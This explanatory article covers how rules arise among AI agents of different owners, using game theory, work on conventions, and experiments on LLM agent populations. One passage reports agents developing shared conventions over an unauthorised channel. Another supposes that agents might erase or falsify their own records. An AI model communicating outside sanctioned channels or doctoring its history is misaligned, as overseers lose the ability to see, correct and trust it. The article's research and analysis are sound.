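# Emergent and designed governance among AI agents

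## What governance among AI agents consists of

Governance among AI agents means making rules for a population of agents, monitoring whether the agents follow them, penalizing violations, and revising the rules when they fail. An AI agent here is a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through digital tools, observe the outcome and repeat. Companies already use such agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and these agents increasingly deal with agents that belong to someone else. A company that owns every agent in a system can set the rules, but when the agents have different owners, no one has that authority by default. Governance then has to come from the agents themselves, through conventions, reciprocity and commitments, from institutions that people design, or from a mixture of the two.

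Suppose three firms each run a coding agent, and the agents share a test server that can run only one job at a time. If two jobs arrive together, the server stalls and both fail. No firm can give orders to another firm's agent. Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. An agent scored +1 if it requested a unit and the total stayed within capacity, or if it held back and the total went over. Otherwise it scored −1. The agents saw recent totals but could not communicate. Over 43 runs, agents built on larger models overloaded the resource 72.5% of the time, and agents built on smaller models 53.8%. The agents would have done much better if they had ignored the history and each requested at random, with a probability equal to capacity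 divided by the number of agents. Three agents sharing one unit this way would overload it 25.9% of the time.

The comparison between larger and smaller models is shaky because other settings also varied between runs, and the models (GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the larger ones) are no longer current. The gap from the random baseline is more informative, and part of it comes from the scoring rather than from a lack of skill. With three agents and one unit, if two agents each request with probability 1/3, the third scores by requesting when both hold back, which happens 4 times in 9, and by holding back when both request, which happens 1 time in 9. Each agent therefore does better by requesting more often, until all three request half the time and the resource overloads in half of all rounds. The larger models did even worse, although this comparison is rough because their figure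 pools several set-ups. Mori and Johnson suspect that agents reasoning alike from the same history end up making the same choices.

A rota would avoid every overload and waste nothing, but the agents in the experiment had no channel for agreeing on one and would have had no way to tell which agent broke it.

### Four functions and who supplies them

Setting a rota for the shared server is rule-making, one of the four functions of governance. The other three are noticing when an agent uses the server out of turn, penalizing that agent, and changing the rota when a fourth firm arrives. Either the agents or an outsider could perform each function.

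| Function | Supplied by the agents | Supplied by an outside designer |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | The agents fall into taking turns, or agree on a rota | The server's operator publishes a rota |
| Monitoring | Each agent checks the queue against the rota | The operator logs every job by owner |
| Sanctioning | The others stop swapping turns with an agent that jumped the queue | The operator suspends the offender's account |
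| Revising | The agents shift to a new pattern when a fourth firm joins | The operator rewrites the rota |

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) defines an institution among agents as a recurring arrangement that shapes later access, obligations or flows of resources. A declared rule may or may not produce such an arrangement, so publishing a rota is not enough to govern anything. Not every working rule needs all four functions. A convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, can survive without any sanction (a penalty that agents or an institution impose on a rule-breaker), because an agent that departs from it mostly hurts itself. Monitoring and sanctions are needed for rules that an agent can gain by breaking.

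Who can perform the four functions depends heavily on who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the minimum shared governance that the interacting agents can rely on. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can perform all four functions alone. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment on agreed rules, and each gives up the power to correct the whole system by itself. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority, and any governance comes from many centres.

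Most of the experimental evidence comes from agents under a single owner, which are easier to govern. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a constitution for agents of different owners, reviews earlier systems and finds that all of them were built on the assumption that one organisation controls the agents and can impose rules by fiat. These include Project Sid, a 2024 simulation in which norms emerged among 1,000 agents. Norms that form under a single owner are still norms, but they are weaker evidence about agents whose owners compete, since those owners may instruct or replace an agent so that it stops complying.

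*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) includes rules from a host platform in its definition of an agent society. This excludes agents that meet on the open internet through ad hoc channels, with no common protocol and no way to resolve disputes. The definition is harmless enough, but whether such agents could develop a protocol and a way to resolve disputes on their own needs to be tested rather than settled by definition.

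### Designed, emergent and hybrid arrangements

Computer scientists who study norms in multi-agent systems distinguish three main approaches, described in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025). In the prescriptive approach, a designer writes explicit obligations, permissions and prohibitions and imposes them from outside. In the emergent approach, norms develop through repeated interaction, imitation and feedback. Agents enforce these norms without a central authority, by rewarding and punishing their peers or passing on judgments about them. A hybrid approach gives the agents some norms at the start and lets them develop more. According to Darius and colleagues, the emergent approach can adapt to settings where nobody could write the rules in advance, but the norms it produces may be inefficient, unstable or unjust, depending on the feedback among the agents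 and on where the population started.

In a designed institution, someone outside the interaction deliberately sets up the rules and enforcement, whereas in emergent governance they arise from the agents' own choices. Many real arrangements will be hybrids, which can be described more precisely with the table above than with a single label. The server's operator might publish the rota and log every job, but let the agents decide how to treat a queue-jumper. The rules and monitoring would then come from a designer, and the sanctions from the agents.

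Emergent practices can also develop inside a designed institution and work against it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents developed shared conventions over an unauthorised channel. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens its case for institutional design with this incident.

### Three older accounts of rules

The idea that order can arise without a designer owes much to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Kinds of Order in Society*, a reprint of a 1964 essay, Hayek (1981) distinguished an organization, which someone arranges to a plan, from a spontaneous order, which forms when many individuals respond to their own circumstances under some common rules. For example, iron filings on paper above a magnet form a figure whose general shape is predictable, though the position of each filing is not. Someone who understands the forces at work can create the conditions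 for such an order, and may get one far more complex than any planner could assemble piece by piece, but gives up control over the details.

Hayek thought that some of the rules behind a spontaneous order have to be enforced. People follow some rules because their surroundings are similar and others because they share a culture. But each individual would gain by disregarding certain other rules, even though the order forms only if people generally obey them. Someone has to make people obey these rules, and Hayek wrote that this requires an organization. A market under enforced law is therefore a hybrid in the sense given above.

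Spontaneous order is a narrower idea than emergent governance. An essay on the economics website Econlib excludes committee decisions and negotiated outcomes, because somebody coordinated them through an agreed procedure. If agents vote on their own rota, the rota counts as emergent governance because no outsider designed it, but by the essay's definition it would not be a spontaneous order.

The economic historian Douglass North, in *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), defined institutions as formal constraints such as laws and constitutions, informal constraints such as norms and conventions, and the way each is enforced. The distinction between formal and informal differs from the one between designed and emergent, because agents can write a formal rule for themselves and an operator can nudge agents into an informal habit. North also argued that those with the bargaining power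 to make formal rules usually make them in their own interest, and he saw no guarantee that a society's institutions will be efficient. Similarly, rules designed by a platform's owner may serve the owner, and rules that agents negotiate among themselves may serve the agents with the strongest bargaining position.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources, and her account best fits the fourth function, revision. She distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern everyday conduct, such as firm A's agent using the server on the hour. Collective-choice rules determine how operational rules can be changed, for instance by a majority of the three firms. Constitutional rules determine who takes part in those choices and with what authority, such as whether a fourth firm gets a vote. Agents might run the operational level by themselves while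 people keep control of the constitutional one. Törnberg recommends roughly that division, in which humans have authority over collective purposes and acceptable risks, and agents choose their means within those limits. He offers it as a proposition to test in experiments, since agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured in ways that people cannot.

### Why a promise is not enough

Whether agents keep a rule that no outsider enforces depends on what they gain by breaking it. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time. Suppose two firms' agents, A and B, share a server. Each can cooperate by staying within its half of the capacity, or defect by taking more. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

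| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In this game, an agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it leaves each agent with 1, although both would have 2 if both cooperated.

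If the agents talk first, B can promise to cooperate. If A assigns probability $q$ to B's keeping its word, cooperating earns A an average of $2q$, and defecting earns $3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q$. A therefore gains 1 by defecting whatever $q$ is, even if the promise makes A certain that B will cooperate. The same holds for B, whose promise doesn't change the numbers in the table.

Sanctions can make cooperation the better choice. If someone detects a defection with probability $d$ and then takes away $s$ points, defecting earns $1 + 2q - ds$, and cooperating earns more whenever $ds > 1$. With perfect monitoring, any penalty above 1 point is enough. If monitoring catches one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 4 points. Weaker monitoring therefore requires harsher sanctions, which is a problem for agents that can do little more to each other than refuse the next deal.

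People do better than this theory predicts. Ostrom (2009) reported in *Beyond Markets and States* that communication alone, which game theorists call cheap talk, led participants in experiments on shared resources to overharvest less and earn more together. *AgentCity* reports that groups in Ostrom's experiments reached 37% of the possible efficiency without communication, and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose sanctions on themselves. Presumably people have motives that the payoff table omits, such as discomfort at breaking their word.

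Language models may not have the same motives. According to *AgentCity*, a 2025 replication by Dante found that five language-model agents reached full efficiency when they had both covenants and sanctions, but failed when they could only communicate. One experiment with five agents is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

### What an agent's own commitment can be

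An agent makes a commitment when it limits its own later choices in a way that others can rely on. People use the word for acts of very different strength. A promise is the weakest of these and hardly meets the definition.

A firm can make a public promise by publishing a policy, such as that its agent will never take more than half the server. This does not change the payoffs in a single round, but it can matter in later rounds because a public statement makes a breach easier to recognise and to hold against the firm. Economists call an informal agreement a relational contract when it holds only because both sides value the future relationship. With AI agents, even a sincere policy may be a poor forecast of what the agent does, because, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*, developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising.

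If each agent can read the program that will make the other's choice, it can cooperate on the condition that the other program does too. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium even in a single round, which is called a program equilibrium. This requires each agent to run the program it shows, since otherwise showing the program is no more binding than a promise.

A signed contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose the two agents agree that any defector loses 2 points and that a third party will collect them. A lone defector now ends with 1 instead of 3, so neither agent gains by defecting while the other cooperates. Cooperating is also better against a defector, since it yields 0 and defecting yields −1. But someone has to establish that a defection took place, identify the agent responsible and find something to take from it. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents lack the identity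 and registration systems that human contracts rely on. A court could hold a registered human owner liable, or the law could give agents assets of their own that a court can seize, but either would require systems that do not yet exist. Without durable records, an agent might also erase or falsify its history.

Code and contracts, the two kinds of commitment that can change behaviour in a single encounter, may both depend on infrastructure that someone other than the agents has built, such as a host that runs the code as shown or a smart contract (a program on a shared ledger that makes payments automatically). Every emergent order arguably relies on some infrastructure, but a network that only carries messages does not impose penalties. Where the infrastructure itself imposes the penalty, a designer has supplied the sanctioning function, and the arrangement is a hybrid even if the agents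 freely chose the terms of their contract.

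## Conventions that form without a designer

Some rules hold without any penalty. Drivers can use either side of the road as long as they all pick the same one. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game because the players' interests coincide and they only have to match each other's choices. As before, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
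| A keeps right | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both drivers to keep left, and also for both to keep right. Suppose drivers meet at random and a share $p$ of them keeps right. The average payoff is then $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ for keeping right and $1 - 2p$ for keeping left, so keeping right is better whenever $p$ is above one half. The advantage is 0.4 points per meeting when 60% keep right and 1.6 points when 90% do. Drivers lose more points by departing from the convention when more of the others follow it, so a convention enforces itself once most agents have adopted it.

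The philosopher David Lewis used games like this one in *Convention* (1969) to argue that conventions grow out of coordination problems that a community faces repeatedly. His main example was language, in which speakers use a word in a certain way because they expect others to do the same. He defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that nearly everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow provided the others do, although some other regularity would also have worked. He also required all of this to be common knowledge in the community.

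### Choosing the rule in advance or leaving it to the agents

Two computer scientists, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, studied both ways of getting such a rule among artificial agents. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), they asked how designers could choose laws before a system runs, so that programs by different programmers can coexist. They applied the idea to mobile robots. If every robot keeps to the right, the robots don't need a central controller or a negotiation each time two of them meet. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes social laws as constraints that remove bad equilibria but otherwise leave each agent free. It traces electronic institutions, which run the rules of interaction as software, back to these laws.

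Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, no longer assumed a designer. They defined conventions in game-theoretic terms, asked which are consistent with individual rationality, and studied how a convention emerges when agents update their choices based on their own encounters.

In a pure coordination game, a law fixed in advance needs no more enforcement than an emergent convention, because each agent benefits from obeying it once the others do. A designer can choose which side of the road robots use and spare them the early collisions, but has to foresee the situation and reach every programmer. Agents that learn from encounters don't need that foresight, but they go through a period of failures first, and nobody chooses which convention they settle on.

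### The naming game

Agents built on language models can reach a convention by the second route. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had populations of 24 agents play a naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. Each meeting had four steps:

1. The program picked two agents at random.
2. Each agent chose one letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. The program shuffled the list every time, so a letter's position could not favour it.
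3. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50.
4. Each agent's memory recorded the two letters and the payoff. It held the last five meetings and started out empty.

The prompt described a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2 and asked the model which letter Player 1 should pick. It did not mention a population or a change of partners, so no agent could aim for a letter that the whole group would share. The agents met only part of Lewis's definition of a convention, because they came to follow a regularity but had no expectations about the wider group.

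Most early meetings failed, but once one letter became more common than the others, it quickly replaced them. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B agreed on a letter by population round 15. Only Llama 2 70B, the oldest model, took longer. If a population round means as many meetings as there are agents, as it does in the group's later work, each agent needed about 30 meetings. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached consensus in a similar number of population rounds, and agents choosing among all 26 letters reached consensus too.

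These models date from 2023 and 2024, and every population consisted of copies of one model. Agents with different owners may well run on different models, which could make conventions slower to form or harder to predict.

### Biased populations of unbiased agents

Some letters won far more often than others, although interchangeable letters should win about equally often over many runs. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and recorded how a Llama 3.1 agent responded to each possible history.

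With an empty memory, the agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly different from chance. After one meeting, it almost always kept its letter if the two had matched and switched to its partner's if they had differed. It still had no significant preference overall. A preference for M appeared at the third choice. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q 45.1% of the time, whereas an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose M 84.8% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, these two figures would be equal. Across the likely histories, the agent now chose M 56.3% of the time. M therefore matched more often, more agents kept it, and all 40 runs ended in consensus on M.

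Llama 3 also converged on M in all 40 runs, Llama 2 in 36 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 26. The result for Claude is weak evidence of bias, since 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, does not seem to cause the bias. A version of Llama 3.1 without this training showed no initial preference between two random strings, but leaned towards one by the second choice.

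Nobody is worse off if a population settles on M. But Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the letters with pairs of words such as "her" and "his" or "straight" and "gay". They extracted each model's choice probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories, given five meetings and two words, and used them to simulate populations. This allowed far larger groups than calling the models directly. Interaction sometimes strengthened a single agent's preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". Given "her" and "his", GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations converged on "his", and Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations on "her", although single agents of all four models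 behaved almost identically.

Size also made the outcome more predictable. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. Flint and colleagues explain this with an equation for very large populations:

$$\dot{x}_k = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\, x_i x_j - x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of agents whose memory is in state $k$, $\dot{x}_k$ is the rate at which that share changes, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting an agent in state $j$. Agents leave a state when they play and enter it through the meetings counted in the sum. When all agents agree on either word, the shares usually stay constant. For most combinations of model and words, however, either only one of the two unanimous states is stable, or both are stable and the usual starting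 point leads to a particular one. A few chance early matches can lead a small group to the other word, but their effect averages out in a large group. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few combinations never settled, such as large Llama 3.1 populations choosing between "old" and "young".

An operator who tests agents one at a time, or in a group of 20, may therefore not learn which convention 10,000 of them will adopt. The finding also qualifies the idea that such conventions have no designer. No one chose "his" for the GPT-4o agents, but in a large enough population, their shared model determined the result in advance.

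### How many stubborn agents can overturn a convention

An established convention persists if nobody disturbs it, with one exception described below. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how well conventions withstand disturbance by filling every agent's memory with one letter and then adding a "committed minority" of agents that always played the other. They counted a convention as overturned if 95% of recent meetings succeeded on the new letter, within 30 population rounds for most models.

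| Model | Population | Stubborn agents needed to overturn M | Stubborn agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A Llama 3.1 population that started on Q switched to M without any stubborn agents. Llama 2 agents on M switched only when stubborn agents were the majority. In comparable experiments with people, the share needed for a switch was about 25%, and estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%. Each figure in the table comes from only ten runs, or three for Llama 3.

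Short memories help explain how a small group can win. Suppose each ordinary agent copies whichever letter most of its last three partners played, and a share $c$ of the population always plays Q. If Q makes up a share $q$ of all plays, an ordinary agent sees Q at least twice in three meetings with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. The population is in balance when

$$q = c + (1-c)(3q^2 - 2q^3)$$

If $c$ is below 1/9, this equation has a solution with $q$ below 1/4, and a population that starts on M keeps mostly playing M. If $c$ is above 1/9, the only solution is $q = 1$, and Q takes over. With a memory of five meetings, the threshold rises to about 16.5%. Llama 3, which had a memory of three in this test, needed 12.5% to overturn M, and Claude, with a memory of five, needed 21%, so the rule's predictions are fairly close for both. Its predictions are far off for the other models, presumably because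 those models respond so differently to the two letters.

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), when 10% of agents were stubborn, they moved the population's mean opinion by at most 0.15 but often prevented agreement. The share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 100% to 0% for Llama, from 91.4% to 9.9% for Mistral, and from 100% to 83.3% for Gemma-4B. This appears to contradict the results above, but 10% is below most of the thresholds in the table, and in the naming game too, a minority below the threshold left the population in a mixed state. A group too small to impose its own convention may therefore still be able to break an existing one.

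Agents can also shift a convention, including one that people share, if there are enough of them. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports on a game in which people and agents described things to one another. With one agent for every seven people, consensus was 8% stronger than in groups of people alone. When the proportion of agents was high, the people moved towards the agents' wording.

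### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), an August article on the science news site ScienceAlert, describes a much larger case. The experiment comes from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026 under a slightly different title. Half the agents start with one meaningless option, such as the letter k, and half with another, such as z. At each step the program picks one agent, shows it a list of the other agents and their current options, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory and earn no reward, and the prompt does not ask them to agree.

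De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. They measured the balance of opinion as $m = (N_+ - N_-)/N$, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of agents on each side and $N$ is the size of the group. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent picks the first option closely followed the formula

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

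The number $\beta$, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports k, so that $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 1$, an agent picks k about 60% of the time, which reproduces the existing split. With $\beta = 0.5$, it picks k 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks away. With $\beta = 3$, it picks k 77% of the time, and the majority grows. A lasting majority therefore requires $\beta$ above 1. Reaching unanimity within a reasonable time requires a higher $\beta$, equal to roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

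For most models, $\beta$ fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which unanimity became practically unreachable. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $\beta$ was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group they examined. The 1,000-agent figure for GPT-4 Turbo is weakly supported, however, because the timing of consensus at that size comes from a single run.

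The cause of the limit is also unclear. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalysed the result and attributed the limit to perception. In its analysis, agents recognised a strong majority at every group size but got worse at detecting a narrow one as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, but found that performance on simple counting tasks did not differ much between models or list lengths.

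The naming game offers some support for the perception account. Llama 3 70B agents could reach consensus only in groups of up to about 30 when each had to read the whole list, but 200 of them reached it in the naming game, where each saw only its own last few meetings. The game also gave agents a memory and a reward for matching, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. If perception is the cause, an operator could raise the limit by publishing a running count, without choosing the convention.

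### When interests diverge

A convention can survive some conflict of interest. Suppose agents A and B have to agree on a file format. If both use A's favourite, A earns 2 points and B earns 1. If both use B's favourite, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose different formats, neither earns anything. Once both use A's format, B would lose a point by switching alone, so the convention holds even though B would prefer the other one. Reaching a convention is harder than keeping one. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) placed agents with different assigned preferences on a network and observed whether they could agree on a colour. On one type of network, ChatGPT agents were effective at following the majority of their neighbours but reached full agreement in only 18 of 30 runs. Agents that follow their neighbours can get stuck in clusters of different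 colours, because most of each agent's neighbours already share its colour. Escaping a convention that is worse for everyone is harder still, because no agent gains by leaving first.

Wide adoption does not keep a rule in place when following it requires an agent to give something up for the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma over the shared server, an agent gains 1 point by defecting whether 10% or 99% of the others cooperate, so there is no threshold above which cooperating becomes the better choice. The naming game always gave both partners the same reward, and the 1,000-agent experiment gave none, so neither tested whether agents would give something up to benefit others.

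## Reciprocity and reputation as self-enforcing rules

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two agents will meet again, each can base its next choice on the other's last one. The agents can then punish defection themselves, and one that defects now may lose points later.

### How retaliation becomes a rule

Suppose the agents of firms A and B share their server repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each round, the game continues with probability $\delta$, called the continuation probability. A game lasts $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds on average, or five when $\delta = 0.8$.

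Both agents could follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. If neither ever defects, each can expect a total of

$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta}$$

An agent that defects now gets 3 points at once but only 1 in each later round, for a total of $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good if

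$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $2 \ge 3 - 2\delta$, so $\delta$ must be at least 1/2. At $\delta = 0.8$, cooperating earns 10 points and defecting earns 7. The threat is credible because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

The uncertain ending matters because if both agents know that round 10 is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both defect. A threat to defect in round 10 then deters nobody in round 9, and the same reasoning removes cooperation from every earlier round. Language models don't always reason this way. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that Qwen 2.5 models contributed more to a shared pot when the game had no fixed end, as the theory predicts, but did not cut their contributions in an announced final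 round. This result comes from a working draft on one older family of models, and Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models in which cooperation did collapse in the last round.

Grim trigger is one case of a general result, called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If a pattern of play gives each player a higher average payoff than that player could guarantee alone (1 point per round in this game), then some equilibrium of the repeated game produces that pattern when $\delta$ is high enough.

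Repetition makes a good rule possible but doesn't select it, because many other patterns also qualify, including unfair ones. Suppose A's agent takes more than its half of the server in every third round, while B's agent always stays within its own. A averages 2.33 points and B averages 1.33. B would get only 1 if cooperation broke down, so when $\delta$ is at least about 0.83, the threat of permanent retaliation keeps B following a rule that favours A. Constant defection by everyone is also an equilibrium, whatever $\delta$ is. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem that covers both repetition and reputation, and notes that universal defection remains an equilibrium under each.

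### The share that reciprocity needs

One way to ask which rule will win is to suppose that successful strategies spread. Firms might replace agents that earn little with copies of agents that earn more. The biologist John Maynard Smith and the geneticist George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) to describe a strategy that, once common, can keep out any rare alternative. Let $E(S,T)$ be the payoff of strategy $S$ against strategy $T$. Then $S$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $T$, either

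$$E(S,S) > E(T,S)$$

or

$$E(S,S) = E(T,S) \quad\text{and}\quad E(S,T) > E(T,T)$$

A rare newcomer meets $S$ almost every time, so it dies out if it does worse against $S$ than $S$ does against itself. If the two do equally well against $S$, the outcome depends on the occasional meetings with the newcomer, and $S$ drives the newcomer out only if it does better in those meetings than the newcomer does.

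Tit-for-tat retaliates more mildly than grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. At $\delta = 0.8$, its expected totals against constant defection are as follows, with each payoff going to the row strategy.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 4 |
| Constant defection | 7 | 5 |

Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the four further rounds expected, for a total of 4. The defector gets 3 in the first round and the same 4 points after that, for a total of 7. If a share $x$ of the population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and agents meet at random, tit-for-tat earns $10x + 4(1-x) = 4 + 6x$ on average, and constant defection earns $7x + 5(1-x) = 5 + 2x$. Tit-for-tat therefore does better when $x$ is above 1/4. Under replicator dynamics,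 in which strategies that earn more than average grow as a share of the population, tit-for-tat spreads if it starts at 30% of the population but dies out if it starts at 20%.

For other continuation probabilities, the threshold is $(1-\delta)/\delta$, which is 11% at $\delta = 0.9$ and 100% at $\delta = 0.5$. Reciprocity can also start from a much smaller share if reciprocators deal with one another often enough. In a population of defectors, who earn about 5 points each, a few tit-for-tat agents do better than the defectors if more than one in six of their games are with one another. A firm with several agents in the same market could arrange for them to meet that often.

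### Why reciprocity is not evolutionarily stable

Tit-for-tat and constant defection can each keep the other out once common. Tit-for-tat earns 10 points among tit-for-tat agents, where a defector earns 7, and a defector earns 5 among defectors, where tit-for-tat earns 4. But an evolutionarily stable strategy must resist every alternative, and tit-for-tat doesn't resist unconditional cooperation. Agents that always cooperate earn 10 points against tit-for-tat, which also earns 10 against them and against itself. Tit-for-tat therefore meets neither part of the definition, so selection doesn't keep unconditional cooperators out, and their share can drift upwards by chance.

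Unconditional cooperators make defection more profitable. A defector earns 15 points against an agent that always cooperates, but 7 against one that plays tit-for-tat. If a share $c$ of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest play tit-for-tat, a rare defector earns an average of $7 + 8c$ points. This exceeds the 10 points that cooperators earn from each other once $c$ is above 37.5%. The population can then no longer punish defectors enough to deter them, but nobody would notice until the first defector arrived, because every agent may have cooperated until then.

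Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy (one that does not randomise) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if further rounds are likely enough. For any pure strategy, there are others that behave identically when paired with it but respond differently to some third strategy. For example, tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it always cooperates with tit-for-tat. Suppose a few suspicious agents join them, which defect in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat retaliates against the first defection, and the two then alternate defections, which earns tit-for-tat 6.67 points at $\delta = 0.8$. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection and earns 8. It therefore spreads, even though tit-for-tat was common and no single newcomer could beat it. Constant defection isn't stable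 either, because suspicious agents do just as well among defectors as the defectors do.

These results concern how strategies, including rare and odd ones, fare over many generations. Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection among six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the payoffs they had earned against each other. Selection eliminated the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, in single-round games but increased cooperation in repeated games. The simulation introduced no strategies beyond those of the six models, so it could not show whether cooperation would later erode in the way Boyd and Lorberbaum described.

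### Reputation among strangers

Tit-for-tat is of little use to an agent that rarely meets the same partner twice. Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community of strangers can still sustain cooperation, even if each member sees only its own encounters. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, and the defections spread until they reach the original offender. A single defection can therefore destroy cooperation for the whole community. Kandori also showed that members can do better if each carries a label that depends on its past conduct, because they can punish only the offenders.

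Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled such a label in 1998 as an image score, which rises when an agent helps someone and falls when it refuses. Agents help partners whose score is high enough, so an agent that helps others gets help from third parties, which is called indirect reciprocity. In the simplest version of the model, cooperation can last only if the probability of knowing a partner's reputation exceeds $c/b$, where $c$ is the cost of helping and $b$ is the larger benefit to the recipient. In the server game, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and its partner gains 2, so agents would have to know their partner's record more than half the time.

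If a reputation score records only whether an agent helped, an agent that refuses to help a known defector loses points, and others may then refuse to help that agent. In later models, the effect of a refusal on the score therefore depends on whom the agent refused. This protects agents that punish defectors, but it requires all agents to know more about one another's histories.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can build reputations by gossiping. In each round, one agent of a pair could give up some of its own payoff to help the other, and the two never met again. Agents alternated between the roles of donor and recipient. After each decision, the recipient could send the whole community a message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The prompts told agents to pursue their own long-term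 interest.

If others help only agents with a clean record, a donor gives up $c$ now and receives $b$ in the next round. Helping is worthwhile when $\gamma b \ge c$, or $\gamma \ge c/b$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor with the same role as $\delta$. For the server payoffs the threshold is 1/2, the same as for grim trigger. Without gossip, an agent has no reason to help, and six of the eight models never did. The other two helped 36% and 8% of the time. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from never helping to always helping. When the agents knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as the theory predicts.

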